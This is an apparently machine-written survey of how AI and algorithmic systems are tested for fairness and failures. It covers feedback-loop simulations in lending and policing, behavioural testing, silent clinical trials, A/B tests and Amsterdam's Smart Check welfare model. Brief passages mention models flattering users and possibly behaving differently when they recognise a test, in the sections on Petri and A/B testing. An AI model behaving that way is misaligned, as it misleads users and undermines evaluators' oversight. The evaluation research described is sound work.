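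A police department could apply this correction without changing the software, because it only filters the data going in. Ensign and colleagues tried it on PredPol, a commercial system, in 300 simulated runs of one year each. Without the correction, PredPol's allocations fluctuated wildly and did not settle at the right share. With it, they still fluctuated, but around the right share. The correction cannot help if officers discover a larger share of the crime in one district than in the other on the same number of visits. The researchers assume this does not happen and acknowledge that their solution might fail if it does.

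### Simulating many rounds

Liu and colleagues modeled only one round, arguing that over longer periods the wider economy might matter more than the bank's decisions. Later researchers have modeled more rounds. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) states that fairness corrections often work at first but do worse after several rounds, because their designers treated the system as fixed. It also classifies feedback loops by what the decision affects: the sample, the individual, the features, the outcome or the model. Loops outside lending and policing can work similarly, as when one chatbot's verbal habit enters the next one's training data.

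Inequality can grow even between groups that start out identical. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) shows this with a model and simulations in which selection is fair and based on merit. Places are scarce and go to the highest ranked, so a small lead brings a large reward. Parents pass on their advantages, and success by some members of a group helps the others. A test at the start would find no gap, but one group then gets ahead by chance and stays ahead. Even if the groups later become equal, chance can push them apart again.

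Equal approval rates may also fail to close an existing gap between groups. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) simulated a fairness correction that narrowed the difference in approval rates, but the disadvantaged group's credit scores barely improved with or without it.

Applicants may also give up after repeated refusals. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) presents a lending simulator in which people's past results affect whether they apply again. A lender trained for equality of opportunity satisfied that rule early and then behaved much like one trained only to maximize profit. Between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. Another lender, trained to reduce the wealth gap between the groups, closed it while keeping about two thirds of the maximum profit, and nearly everyone received a loan.

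Results from the Eutopia simulator seem to support generous lending, while Liu and colleagues warn against too much of it. The disagreement arises largely because, in the simulator, borrowers who repay become richer and borrowers who default end up no poorer. An extra loan can therefore never make anyone in the simulator worse off, so the harm that Liu and colleagues describe cannot occur. Running the simulator for longer would not show which assumption is right, because that depends on how defaults affect real households.

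### Searching through the assumptions

When designers don't know how people will respond to a system, they can simulate many possibilities and see which ones matter. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for doing this before the system is built. Designers list the choices they control, such as the lending rule, and the unknowns, such as how much a default lowers a credit score. The tool simulates the combinations, repeating each one until its average result is stable. A regression then estimates how much of the variation in unfairness comes from each choice or unknown.

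She and her colleagues tried FairSense on three systems. For lending, they used 768 combinations of settings, in which borrowers gained 8 to 20 points for repaying a loan and lost 16 to 40 for defaulting. The probability of repayment at which a borrower could expect to break even therefore ranged from 44% to 83%. Another system scores patients' risk of opioid addiction and shows the score to doctors when they prescribe painkillers. Patients who receive too little medication may visit more doctors, which can raise their scores further.

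| System | Combinations | What happened to unfairness | Largest influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lending | 768 | The difference in approval rates grew by 3.2 percentage points on average | The lending rule, with 77% of the variation |
| Opioid risk scores | 168 | The gap in average risk between men and women grew from 0.25% to 2.9% | The type of model, with 97% |
| Predictive policing | 105 | The unevenness of patrols between districts grew from 0.7% to 21.5% | The share of crime discovered outside predicted hot spots, with 69% |

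The search was useful in the opioid example because it showed that the choice between two standard types of model mattered far more than anything the simulation assumed about patients. Many developers would make that choice on accuracy alone. The policing result shows that a department should measure how much crime it misses in places it rarely patrols. A team can also get most of the search's benefit without running every combination. For lending, running 33 well-chosen combinations took six minutes and identified nearly the same main influences as running all 768, which took 2.3 hours.

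FairSense found that a bank seeking only profit was fairer in the long run than one following equality of opportunity, but this lending result needs more caution. The researchers scored each run by how far the difference in approval rates rose above its starting level. A bank that starts with a large difference and keeps it would score well on this measure, which may partly explain why the profit-seeking bank did better.

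She and colleagues state that they did not check their FairSense simulations against the real world, but they offer agreement with earlier models as partial support. For lending, this agreement is looser than it sounds. Liu and colleagues proved that equality of opportunity can do harm, but in their own simulation with the credit scores, it did about as well for the Black group as profit-seeking did. Models can also agree because they share an assumption. FairSense and the urn model both assume that officers find more crime where they patrol more, so both will produce a feedback loop whether or not a real city has one.

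### A simulation of one city

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used Baltimore's own records, which brings the simulation closer to a real case. The study compared PredPol with two versions of hot spot policing, an older approach that maps where past crimes were densest. One version used the last month of records and the other used at least a year. PredPol also assumes that each crime makes more crimes nearby likelier for a while, somewhat as an earthquake makes aftershocks likelier.

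The researchers simulated 300 days from January 2019. They varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes included (aggravated assault only or all types) and whether the system received residents' reports as well as crimes discovered by officers. They ran each of the eight resulting settings 20 times. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a given crime there, so two officers together had a 75% chance.

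Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. In five, it also had the smallest difference between the average shares of police sent to Black and white neighbourhoods. But its distribution of police among neighbourhoods became more unequal over time in all eight settings, compared with six for the one-month hot spot map and three for the longer one. By the last day, the longer hot spot map was the most accurate method in six settings. A city that tried the three methods for a few weeks might well choose PredPol without seeing the inequality grow.

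The direction of the bias depended on which crimes the data included. PredPol's patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it used only aggravated assaults, but towards white neighbourhoods in most settings when it used all crimes. Even with all crimes, Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations. Semsar and colleagues contrast this with Kristian Lum and William Isaac's earlier simulation of drug policing in Oakland, in which patrols kept returning to minority and low-income areas. Semsar and colleagues conclude that a finding from one city, or one type of crime, may not hold for another.

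The comparison with Oakland is weak because the two studies measured crime differently. Lum and Isaac estimated true drug use from public health data, independently of the police, while Semsar and colleagues treated Baltimore's police records as a complete list of crimes, which they acknowledge is untrue. If the police had recorded too many minor offences in one neighbourhood, heavy patrols there would appear justified in the simulation. Semsar and colleagues also gave every neighbourhood the same 40% reporting rate. They describe a simulation based on Bogotá, by Akpinar and colleagues, in which reporting rates differed between districts and the models predicted too few hot spots where victims reported less. The Baltimore results are therefore better evidence of how the three methods respond to the same records than of who is over-policed.

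### Checking the models against real data

All of these simulations use some real data, but none compares its predicted path with what later happened to real people. Palit and colleagues explain that this is difficult because an ordinary credit dataset is a snapshot of decisions made under one lending rule, so it does not show how applicants would have behaved under another. A lender could find out by trying several rules on the public, but the researchers expected some of those rules to do harm.

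*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) comes closest to a real test. It analyses a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, either an algorithm or a human crime analyst, selected at random, chose 20 boxes for officers to patrol, each 500 feet square. The officers received the boxes on a map and did not know which of the two had chosen them. Brantingham and Mohler had helped develop the algorithm, which was the basis of PredPol.

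The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the analyst's days (p = 0.70). Inside the boxes, officers made about twice as many arrests on the algorithm's days. The algorithm had also chosen places with more crime, and the number of arrests per crime was about the same as on the analyst's days in two divisions and lower in the third.

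This is evidence that the algorithm did not immediately make arrests more biased than a human analyst's choices did, but we can learn little from it about the runaway loop. The algorithm used reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles, and did not learn from the arrests that followed its predictions. Even in the urn model, the loop is much weaker when the records come from residents. Algorithm days and analyst days also alternated within the same divisions, so a distortion that built up over months could have affected both and left no difference between them. The arrests on analyst days may also have been biased, which the researchers say they could not assess.

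If patrols prevent crime, a heavily patrolled district will have fewer crimes left to record, which would slow the feedback loop or even reverse it. Neither the urn model nor the Baltimore simulation includes this effect. In the trial, an average amount of patrolling was associated with a 7.4% drop in crime on days with the algorithm's maps, although the trial could not reliably distinguish this from the 3.5% drop on the analyst's days.

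Researchers can still test a model's steps separately, without waiting for a whole city or bank to follow the predicted path. A police department could send a small share of patrols to randomly chosen places and compare how much crime officers discover per visit. A lender could measure from its own records how far borrowers' scores move after repayment or default, and replace the assumed 75 and 150 points with the real figures.

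## Tests of a working model before release

The simulations of lending and policing had to rely on assumptions about how a system would behave. Once a model runs, testers can give it inputs and look at its outputs. They can test a model they built or one they rent or download from another company. What they learn depends on which inputs they choose and what they count as a failure.

### Errors by group

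Suppose a system has an error rate of 2% for 95% of its users and 20% for the other 5%. The average error rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20%, or 2.9%. A company that accepts any average below 3% would release the system, although the error rate is ten times as high for the smaller group. The average is also a poor guide to improvement. Halving the majority's error rate lowers the average to 1.95%, while cutting the smaller group's rate from 20% to 2% lowers the average only to 2%.

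Disaggregated evaluation avoids this problem by reporting errors separately for each group or condition. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) explains that the hard part is choosing the groups. Testers often start with race and gender because errors there can add to existing disadvantage. But many datasets don't record either, and guesses from a photograph may be wrong and raise the question of who has the right to label people. Testers can more easily label visible properties such as skin tone, glasses or hair length, but a result about hair length does not establish anything about gender.

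A model can make more errors on a combination of groups than on either group overall. Gender Shades tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and they made more errors on women with darker skin than on women overall or people with darker skin overall. These women made up only 7.4% of one existing collection of photographs and 4.4% of another, so Gender Shades assembled a new one from the parliamentary websites of three African and three European countries. Dividing test data into combinations can also leave few people in each. Two genders, four age bands and five ethnic groups make 40 combinations, so a test of 3,000 people has an average of 75 in each and far fewer in the rarest.

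A gap between groups may also have a cause other than group membership. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that face recognition systems missed more true matches for Asian people than for Black or white people, but the time between the two photographs may explain the difference. Testers can hold such factors constant, but this may hide a real problem. Poor lighting harms face detection more for people with darker skin, so a test run only in good light would miss that gap. In one study of speech recognition, five commercial systems made more errors for Black speakers than for white speakers even when both groups said the same words, which suggested that the problem was in how the systems processed sound.

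### Groups that nobody has labelled

A tester cannot split results by a property that nobody recorded. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) used an automatic method to look for groups of medical images that share such a property. A general-purpose image model turned each image into a list of numbers describing its appearance. A clustering program then used those numbers and the answers of the model under test to sort the images into 15 groups, and the researchers calculated the tested model's accuracy in each group.

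They first tried this on chest X-rays to which they had added two artificial marks, both linked to disease in the training data. Splitting the results by one mark did not reveal a much larger gap caused by the other. The clustering program found that gap with no prior information about either mark.

The model under test checked unaltered X-rays for enlarged hearts. It was about 90% accurate in most of the discovered groups but below 60% in some. Splitting the results by 20 recorded attributes, including age, sex and other illnesses, revealed no group with accuracy that low.

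A second model, for detecting skin cancer, was only 5% accurate in one group of 738 images. Of these, 721 showed harmless lesions, so at least 680 of the errors must have been false alarms. This may not be surprising, because the clustering relied partly on the model's predictions. It may have grouped together lesions that the model classified as cancerous, and most such predictions will be wrong where cancer is rare.

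Automatic discovery can find a group without explaining what its members have in common. The X-ray groups it found did not match patients' age, sex or ethnicity, so somebody would have to examine the images to work out what they shared. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) makes the same criticism of automatic discovery in general, that the groups can be hard to interpret clinically.

### Changing one detail at a time

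Measuring accuracy requires correct answers to compare with. Behavioural testing can often do without them, because it checks how an output responds to a small, controlled change in the input. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted the idea from software engineering in a method called CheckList. It has three types of test, shown here for a program that rates how positive a sentence is:

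| Type of test | What the tester does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum functionality | Writes simple inputs with known answers | "The food is not poor" should not count as negative |
| Invariance | Makes a change that should not affect the answer | Replacing one city with another should not change the rating |
| Directional expectation | Makes a change that should push the answer a known way | Adding "You are lame" should not make the rating more positive |

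A tester can turn one sentence into hundreds by writing a template and filling its gaps from word lists. CheckList also suggests abilities to test, such as handling negation, typos and the order of events.

In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial programs from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. All three failed at least 90% of the time on sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Replacing one place name with another changed the Google program's rating in 20.8% of cases.

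They also tested a reading program that had scored 93.2 out of 100 on a standard benchmark. Given a text such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is", it wrongly named the man as the doctor 89.1% of the time. When the names were swapped, it wrongly named the woman only 3.2% of the time. For secretaries, the bias was reversed. The benchmark score did not reveal this pattern, which could lead to unfair treatment of applicants if an employer used the program to read job applications.

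The team behind Microsoft's program then tried CheckList for about five hours. They already had extensive tests and years of customer feedback, but they found many previously unknown faults, including some in abilities their own tests covered. This is good evidence that a tested product can reach customers with simple faults. Nobody measured how often customers encountered these faults.

In a separate experiment, 18 people had two hours to test a program that detects duplicate questions. Those without guidance found an average of 2.2 faults they considered worth fixing. Those given CheckList's list of abilities found 5.5, and those who also had the template tool found 6.2. The template tool raised the average number of examples per test from 5 to 198, but people who had it found less than one additional fault on average. Most of the benefit seems to have come from telling people what to test.

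Newer tools apply the method to large language models. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes a program that makes 36 kinds of change to the input text and compares the model's answers before and after. In one test, GPT-4o received a sentence about where glaciers form and a question the sentence did not answer. It correctly replied "unknown", but gave a wrong answer after the program added random spaces to the text. The program could flag the inconsistency without being given the correct answer.

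On average, 18% of the 561,267 runs on three older models failed. The researchers checked 937 failures by hand and found that between 0% and 70% were false alarms, depending on the task and the change. Some false alarms occurred because the program misjudged whether two differently worded answers meant the same thing. A fuller study by the same researchers, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), repeated failing tests ten times. On average, 21% of genuine failures and 23% of false alarms recurred every time, so repetition did not help distinguish them. People who use such a tool will probably need to spend time reading its results.

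### Deciding whether an answer should change

A changed detail in a prompt sometimes justifies a different answer. A person's sex may matter to a medical question but should not affect help with a spreadsheet. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender. They labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer, following rules they had developed with experts.

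Many bias tests ask a model for a yes or no, or a choice from a list. Demir and colleagues argue that these tests miss differences in ordinary replies, such as a patronising tone or less detailed advice. Comparing the wording of replies would flag harmless paraphrases, so they compared quality scores from a reward model, a program trained on people's preferences between answers. The reward model was also biased, scoring the same reply higher when the prompt described a white or male person. One of their solutions was to swap the demographic words in one reply and score both replies under the same prompt. Even so, two replies can score equally well while steering a man and a woman towards different careers.

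They also found that ordinary reinforcement learning, a standard stage of training, improved replies on average but widened the difference in quality between groups, which a developer who tracked only the average would have missed.

Researchers can also use expert judgement to decide whether a change should matter. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five language models and ten doctors descriptions of patients, some with the gender changed or removed and some rewritten in a more emotional or hesitant tone. The models and doctors judged whether each patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. On the original descriptions, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of doctors 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.5% for individual doctors. Its accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points when the descriptions used more colourful language.

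Because some rewrites may have changed the medical facts, the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the majority of doctors gave the same advice before and after the rewrite. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average, and two other models lost 13 or more. Selecting cases this way makes the doctors look steady almost by definition, so the results don't fairly compare doctors with models, but they do suggest that most of the models' changes were unjustified. MedGemma had the lowest accuracy on the original descriptions but lost only 1.3 points, so picking the most accurate model would not have identified the steadiest one. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

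### Tools for designers

Designers often know a product's users better than its engineers do, but many cannot write the code needed to test a model. *fAIlureNotes* (Moore, Liao and Subramonyam, 2023) presents a tool that lets designers test models that detect objects in photographs. Its running example is a language-learning app that names the objects in a user's picture.

The designer first describes some users and situations, such as a tourist walking through Berlin, and uploads or generates suitable pictures. Before running the model, the designer draws a box around each object the app should recognise and labels it. The tool then compares these boxes and labels with the model's output and sorts the differences into wrong labels, missed objects and unnecessary detections. It also shows when a label is not among the model's categories, for example when the designer labelled a taxi but the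 model has no "taxi" category and detected a car.

The designer rates how serious each failure would be for the user, and the tool suggests more pictures to try. The tool then totals the failures for each type of user. On a final screen, the designer groups similar failures and writes down how the app should handle them, perhaps by asking the user to retake a tilted photograph.

Moore and colleagues tested fAIlureNotes with eight designers and two product managers in one-hour sessions. Each participant also examined the same model through its interactive model card on Hugging Face, which combines documentation with a box for testing the model on pictures. One aim was to see whether participants could turn what they saw into design decisions. With fAIlureNotes, all ten did so, recording an average of 1.6 groups of failures and 1.4 remedies. With the model card, five described patterns aloud,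 but nobody wrote or drew any design ideas.

The comparison favoured fAIlureNotes because it has a screen for recording ideas, which the model card lacks, and because participants received a detailed walkthrough only for fAIlureNotes. They took about six minutes per picture with fAIlureNotes, compared with five with the model card, so they could try only a few pictures.

A more persuasive result is that two thirds of the objects they labelled were outside the model's categories. A standard accuracy test uses only categories the model has learned, so it would have missed this mismatch between the model and the app. The researchers did not build the app or check which failures its users would encounter.

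Later tools extend the approach to language models and agents. In *Prototyping Multimodal GenAI Real-Time Agents with Counterfactual Replays and Hybrid Wizard-of-Oz* (2025), Gmeiner, Holstein and Martelaro made an assistant that watches an engineer's screen and offers advice. Their toolkit plays back recordings of people at work and lets a designer pause anywhere, change the assistant's instructions and see what it would have said. Using it, they found that one long set of instructions was too complex for the model to follow, so they split it into several shorter ones. A recording cannot show how the person would have reacted to the new advice.

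*Lexara* (Palani and Setlur, 2026) describes a tool for testing chatbots that analyse data and draw charts. Its test cases come from the recorded sessions of 16 data analysts and include follow-up questions and vague requests, which invented tests often lack. Users can compare models and instructions without programming, and the tool scores charts and explanations separately. Six developers of such chatbots used it for two weeks and found it helpful for choosing between models. All six had taken part in the interviews that shaped the tool, and there was no comparison group, so the study is only weak evidence that the tool improved their choices.

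### Searching for unknown quirks

All these tests check for something the testers had in mind, so testers can miss quirks they didn't expect. They can explore more widely by talking to the model at length, trying strange requests or provoking it, but they still choose what to try.

One way to choose tests is to start from what people will do with the product. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework written mostly by Google employees, recommends mapping users' goals and the steps they take, including likely misuse. For someone checking symptoms, testers would check whether the reply mentions signs that need urgent care, as well as whether its facts are right. The framework describes fixed sets of exam-style questions as a necessary start but not enough to judge real use.

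Automation lets testers try many more conversations. The AI company Anthropic released a tool called Petri in October 2025 and has used it on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. One model, the auditor, simulates a situation and converses with the model under test. Another then scores the conversation for behaviour such as deception or flattery. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that a non-profit took over development in May 2026. The third version, released that month, can test a model with the instructions and software of the real product, a feature added partly because models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

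Petri makes it easy to test a hypothesis about a model, but Anthropic presents it as a way for researchers to explore their own hypotheses, so a person still has to come up with them. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes a more automatic search, which starts from existing benchmarks, generates new questions and groups the model's errors. Models with higher error rates had more groups of errors (a correlation of 0.864), which the researchers take as a sign that these models' failures were more varied. However, more errors may form more groups even if they are no more varied.

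Neither tool would be likely to catch ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, which is not an error or a sign of deception or flattery. Testers could find such a habit without already suspecting it by giving the old and new versions of a model the same ordinary requests and comparing how often each word appears. In 100,000 replies from each version, a word that the new version uses in one reply in 2,000 would appear in about 50, enough to stand out if the old version hardly used it. The comparison would still miss habits that don't show up in single words, such as conceding too easily in a long argument. Ordinary users can find some of these because they try things that no professional tester would.

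### What a clean result allows

Suppose testers run 3,000 independent tests and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of passing every test is (1 − p)^3,000. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 0.001, so at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a service that sends ten million replies a day could fail about 10,000 times a day and still have had a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests.

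If no test fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of tests. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would therefore take about three million tests without a failure. The limit is higher for small groups. If 5% of the 3,000 tests concern a particular group, that group has only 150 tests, and its failure rate could be as high as 2%.

The tests must also be independent. Filling each of 30 templates with 100 different names gives 3,000 sentences, but the model may treat all the sentences from one template alike. In the worst case this amounts to 30 tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to nearly 10%. Even with 3,000 independent tests, the limit doubles to 2 in 1,000 if the person or program checking the outputs misses half of all failures.

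After fixing each fault, Microsoft's team added examples of it to its tests, which is a sensible way to stop old faults from returning. But once developers have adjusted a model to pass those tests, they need new tests to estimate its failure rate, for the same reason that they keep a held-out test set.

Even with fresh tests, the limit applies only to inputs like those tested. For example, 3,000 clean replies to short questions in English place no limit on how often a chatbot fails in Spanish, or in the fortieth message of a conversation. Ribeiro and colleagues make a similar point about the commercial programs, which all passed simple fairness tests with sentences such as "I am a black woman". Passing showed only that the programs were not unfair enough to fail those tests.

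## Trials with people and in live settings before full release

To learn how a loan officer will use a model's scores, or how well the model will perform on next month's applicants, a company has to test it with people, live cases or both. Tests on chosen inputs do not show either. Some of these trials carry little risk because the system has no effect on anybody's loan or medical treatment, while others are effectively small releases.

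### A hidden person in place of the machine

In a Wizard of Oz study, participants use what looks like a working system while a hidden person supplies its outputs. The name comes from the story in which a man behind a screen pretends to be a wizard. Designers use the method when they don't yet have a model good enough to show anyone. In the lending example, a loan officer might work through 20 applications on a realistic screen while a researcher in the next room sends the scores. The researcher can see whether the officer reads each application before looking at the score, and how often the officer overrules it.

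A hidden person playing the part of a machine tends to perform better than the machine would. People understand vague questions and notice when they have said something absurd, so a chatbot with a person behind it may seem more capable than the eventual product. Participants who never meet an error also cannot show how they would respond to one. Designers therefore script errors in advance, deciding which cases the pretend system will get wrong and how confident it will appear.

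These errors need to resemble the ones a model would make. A person who improvises will probably make mistakes on borderline applications, where an officer is already careful, but a model may give a terrible score to an obviously good borrower because of a misread income figure. Designers can copy such errors from an early model or a similar product.

The number of errors is harder to choose. If the finished model will be wrong in 5% of cases, an officer who handles 20 applications will see one error on average, and 36% of officers will see none. Scripting four errors for each officer would give the researchers more errors to study, but officers who see a system fail that often may trust it less than they would the real one.

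Scripts can also include unfairness. A researcher could lower the scores of applicants from one district and see whether officers notice. If few do, the lender knows not to rely on its officers to catch a biased model. But the method cannot reveal a model's unknown quirks, because the study's designers wrote every fault themselves. Participants also know that no real applicant will lose a loan, so they may behave differently than they would at work.

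### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the real system runs on live cases, but the people making the decisions cannot see its outputs. Most published examples come from medicine, where these trials are also called "shadow trials" or "silent evaluations" (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence in context*).

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes such a trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which infants would need surgery and which would recover on their own. These infants usually have a scan every three to six months for several years, and some also have painful tests, which a good prediction might spare them.

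The researchers trained the model on 1,643 kidney scans from 294 children, holding back a random fifth for testing. On the test scans, the model had an AUC of 0.90. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen kidney that needed surgery above one that did not. From August to December 2020, doctors treated new patients as usual while a separate team ran the model on the images from each visit and later recorded who had surgery. The AUC fell to 0.50, no better than chance, and at the chosen cut-off the model flagged all 523 scans.

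The team looked for differences between the old and new data. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks instead of 61, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The old images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and when the team saved the new images as JPEGs first, the AUC rose to 0.85. A test on the old images could not have revealed this fault, because they were all JPEGs.

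The researchers had used the first silent trial to repair the model, so they needed new cases to check the repair. They retrained it on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial on 711 scans, where the AUC was 0.91. But at the cut-off, the model caught 97% of the obstructed kidneys and also flagged 46% of the others. Since only 75 of the scans showed obstructed kidneys, about four out of five flags were false alarms.

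Kwong and colleagues also compared results by sex, kidney side, ultrasound machine and postal code. The model caught more than 90% of obstructed kidneys in every group that had any, which they took as support for its safety. But only six of the scans showing obstruction came from girls. The model caught all six, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate as high as 39%. The researchers also surveyed 44 families, and 68% supported using AI in their care. Some of the others worried that it would replace conversations with the doctor.

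Hiding the outputs prevents them from influencing the recorded outcomes. The researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if a surgeon operated on it. If surgeons had seen the scores, a high score might have persuaded one to operate, and the model's prediction would then have counted as correct.

Other silent trials have found smaller drops in performance. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, a system read 884 clinical notes between May and July 2025 and did worse than it had on past records. The researchers attribute this to changes in how staff wrote notes and in the mix of patients. The system's severity grades matched human reviewers' on 62% of the notes. A longer trial can also show whether accuracy declines over time. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, researchers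 ran a model silently on 1,052 admissions and calculated its results monthly for half a year.

Few such studies exist. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases up to February 2026 and included only 18 studies of clinical AI after development. Silent trials were one of five kinds of study included. Direct evidence from live use was limited, came mostly from wealthy countries and was weighted towards radiology. This is too little evidence to establish how well results from silent trials predict results in live use. Checks for bias should at least be routine, and *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* treats them as a core requirement for ethics approval at the silent stage.

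A silent trial cannot show how people react to a system. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* points out that hiding the outputs removed any risk of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. This protected patients but prevented the trial from measuring the bias. Silent trials also raise an ethical problem, because a model may correctly flag a patient whose doctors cannot see the flag. *Transforming sepsis management* warns that running a model silently complicates informed consent.

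### Pilots, staged rollouts and A/B tests

Learning how people react to a system requires showing them its outputs, which a pilot does for a limited number of cases or a limited time. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a medical paper, recommends first using a silent phase to check that data arrive on time and that the system does not produce too many alerts. A pilot should then examine whether staff understand the alerts, why they override them and whether their decisions change as intended. Finally, a larger study should compare patients' outcomes with those of a group treated over the same period without the system.

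In a staged rollout, a company releases a system to a growing share of users and stops if something goes wrong. Suppose a chatbot that sends ten million replies a day has an update that fails once in 20,000 replies. Releasing the update to 1% of users would produce about five failures on the first day, instead of 500 with a full release. Five may be enough to identify the fault, if somebody notices them. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues point out that results from the first days can also be misleading, because new users are still learning.

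An A/B test randomly gives each user one of two versions of a system. If a lender introduced its model in only one branch and approvals fell there, the cause might be the model or a nearby factory closure. Random assignment spreads the effects of events like the closure across both groups, so a difference too large to be due to chance probably comes from the version. The company still has to choose which outcome to compare, and users' immediate preferences can be a poor guide. For example, an A/B test favoured a ChatGPT update that turned out to flatter its users.

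The main weakness of all these designs is that they can miss slow effects. If one group's approvals fell as slowly as in the earlier lending example, a three-month pilot would end with a gap of only 0.6 percentage points, too small to tell from chance. Random assignment does not solve this, and a randomized trial can miss a feedback loop altogether if both versions are later trained on the same pool of records. Staff may also check a system carefully for a few weeks and then stop, which is one reason some researchers observe clinics for much longer.

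### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Smart Check was a model for deciding which welfare applications the city of Amsterdam should investigate. It went through most of these stages, and its apparent bias changed direction on the way. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, studied it with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, and they published their findings in June 2025.

The city had reason to be careful, because Dutch authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud after using an algorithm to create risk profiles. The national government resigned over this in 2021. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), Amsterdam's stated aim was to keep people out of debt, since applicants who receive too much must pay it back.

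Under the existing process, a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and sometimes visit homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening so that investigators could look into fewer people while finding a larger share of real errors, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and scored each applicant on 15 characteristics, which included assets and earlier benefits but not gender, nationality or age.

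**The consultation** drew both approval and opposition. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the Pulitzer Center's republication of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, 15 people who represent welfare recipients, first heard about it in autumn 2021. The council's criticism led the city to use fewer characteristics and to drop age. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that it affected fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

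The city went ahead with the project even though the council had wanted it stopped. Openresearch.amsterdam's short notice *Slimme Check* (2024) later described the council's input as valuable without mentioning this objection. Sloane and colleagues identified this weakness in consultation, which lets the people affected improve a design but not refuse it.

The first version of Amsterdam's welfare fraud model was biased against migrants. The city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. To judge fairness, the city calculated the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives 13.7% for Dutch applicants and 17.7% for others. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to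 be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

Other measures gave different results. Among applicants with nothing to investigate, the model flagged 26% of the Dutch and 44% of the others, a much larger gap. But 40% of its flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33% on others, so by that measure it treated the Dutch worse. When the true rate of problems differs between groups, correcting one of these gaps tends to widen another. The city chose its measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly.

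**The correction** changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, the city gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among cases that had not deserved investigation. The gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared, and internal tests suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. However, Lighthouse Reports found that the correction had widened a gap the city had not checked, between full-time parents and other applicants.

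**The live pilot** took place in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were no more likely to be right. The bias also returned in the opposite direction:

| Stage | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
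| Corrected model, before the pilot | Almost no difference | Men |
| Corrected model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The excess flags are easier to explain than the reversal. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of ordinary applicants. A cut-off suited to the training cases was therefore too low for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have raised it.

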